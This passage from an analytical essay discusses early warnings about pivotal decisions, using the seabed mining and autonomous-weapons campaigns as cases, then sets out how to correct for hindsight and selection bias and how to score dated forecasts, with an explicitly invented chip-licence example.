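A mistake about when deep-seabed mining would begin had more serious consequences. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the United Nations to treat the ocean floor beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind. He and others expected companies to start collecting its metal-rich nodules soon. Governments negotiated from 1973 to 1982 and produced detailed rules for the industry, including limits on production and an obligation to share technology. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the resulting convention, partly because of those rules, and governments rewrote them in 1994. By the end of 2025 no company had begun commercial mining beyond national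 waters.

Early attention still led to an international authority before any company had a mine to defend. The principle of common ownership lasted better than the detailed rules, which depended on forecasts of metal prices and mining costs. This matches Dafoe's warning about blueprints drafted many years ahead. The authority could still fail its first real test, since in April 2025 the United States decided to speed up permits under its own law instead of waiting for it.

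### Autonomous weapons before the campaign

In the mid-2000s a few specialists, among them the physicist Jürgen Altmann and later the roboticist Noel Sharkey, urged governments to limit weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Few such systems existed, and most military programmes were still small. The large disarmament organisations did not take up the issue, and many were busy with cluster munitions, which governments agreed to ban in 2008. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and a coalition launched a campaign in 2013. Governments held informal expert talks from 2014 and formal ones from 2017, but had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025.

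The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), attributes such delays largely to a few well-connected organisations, whose decision to adopt an issue leads others to take it seriously. On her account, the pivotal decision in the 2000s may have belonged to the leaders of those organisations rather than to any defence ministry.

Calling this a missed chance assumes that an earlier campaign could have won. Governments set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But lasers designed to blind are easy to define and had limited military value, whereas autonomy can improve almost any weapon. An earlier start would probably have raised the chance of a treaty, but perhaps only from very low to low.

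### Why lists of cases mislead

People who compile cases like these usually start from the outcome, often because the case is already famous. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) examines whether the standard story of the conference is true, because people cite the conference as a success of early action. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a list of early efforts against technological risks, including the secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction that Szilard gave the British government. The group assesses how well each plausible case fits the category and whether it succeeded. Such a list can show that early recognition is possible, but not how often it happens, because it leaves out warnings that nobody remembers.

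Suppose analysts warn about 200 decisions over twenty years, and 20 decisions in that period are pivotal, including 10 that the analysts warned about. A historian who starts with the pivotal decisions will conclude that analysts recognised half of them, while someone who starts with the warnings will conclude that 5% were right. Both figures are correct, and a reader needs both.

Successful prevention biases the count in the other direction. If six of the ten accurate warnings led someone to avert the harm, those six decisions would look unimportant afterwards. The historian would then count 14 pivotal decisions, only four of them (29%) recognised in advance. But anyone whose warning did not come true can use the same argument to claim credit for preventing a disaster. An analyst can test such a claim by looking at places that took no precautions, or at what happened after the precautions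 ended. Events after the Asilomar precautions ended suggest that they averted little harm.

Knowing the result also distorts memory. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how an event had ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. The US Navy's choice of the light-water reactor, for example, looks like an obvious turning point only in hindsight.

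### A routine for checking a ranking

To guard against hindsight bias, the analyst keeps a dated record of the ranking, its inputs and the reasons for it. The analyst adds new estimates as new entries and does not edit old ones.

Nobody can score an estimate of the counterfactual difference directly, but the analyst can forecast events that it depends on. For the H200 licences, the invented inputs would give entries like these:

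| Assumption in the ranking | Dated forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing mostly keeps the chips out | One in three chance that it admits them freely by the end of 2027 | Large deliveries to Chinese buyers in early 2027 |
| Washington can still change its mind | 80% chance that no law settles the question by March 2027 | Congress writes firm limits into the defence bill |
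| Refusing to sell may be hard to reverse | 50% chance that Chinese buyers would not return to Nvidia after a ban | Buyers return quickly when a restriction ends |

The last forecast can be scored only if somebody imposes a ban and then lifts it. It is still worth recording because it shows which part of the ranking is based on untested opinion.

A single surprise doesn't refute a forecast, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A small number of forecasts is also weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated analyst who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each will still see five or fewer of them happen about 15% of the time. Pooling forecasts across many decisions and several years gives a more reliable test.

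The scoring rule matters when the event is a rare disaster. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1% chance and another 10%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, which are both bad. Their logarithmic scores, minus the natural logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened, are 4.6 and 2.3. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it penalises forecasters more heavily for dismissing something that then occurs.

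They also found that averages of many forecasts beat most individual forecasters, particularly over 25 years. The analyst should therefore collect estimates from several people before those people discuss them. The analyst should also check that estimates for long periods are consistent with those for short ones. If a country has a constant 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, it has a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened.

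When two groups disagree about a decision, each should state in advance which result would change its mind, and by how much. Tetlock and colleagues propose such agreements because advocates on both sides can otherwise explain away almost any evidence. For example, an analyst could ask Huang and Amodei what level of sales by Chinese chipmakers in 2028 would count against their respective views of the H200.

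Analysts should review choices more often when they are likely to close quickly. A choice with a 3% chance of closing each month has a 9% chance of closing within three months and a 31% chance within a year, so a quarterly review is reasonable and an annual one is too slow. A signed contract, a change of minister or a new competitor should prompt an immediate review. The analyst should also record when to give up on a decision. For example, a seabed negotiator could have written in 1973 that detailed mining rules should wait until a company had run a profitable trial.

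The analyst needs to reserve some time and money for decisions that are not on the list. In the cable study, two very different methods together missed three-quarters of what historians later chose. Closely examining a random sample of unlisted decisions gives some idea of what is missing. If none of 50 sampled decisions turns out to be pivotal, the true share of pivotal decisions among the unlisted ones could still be as high as about 6%. How much to reserve is a matter of judgement, but a fifth of the budget would not be excessive for an untested list. When the analyst discovers a pivotal decision that the list missed, they should record which search would have found it and add that search to the next review.
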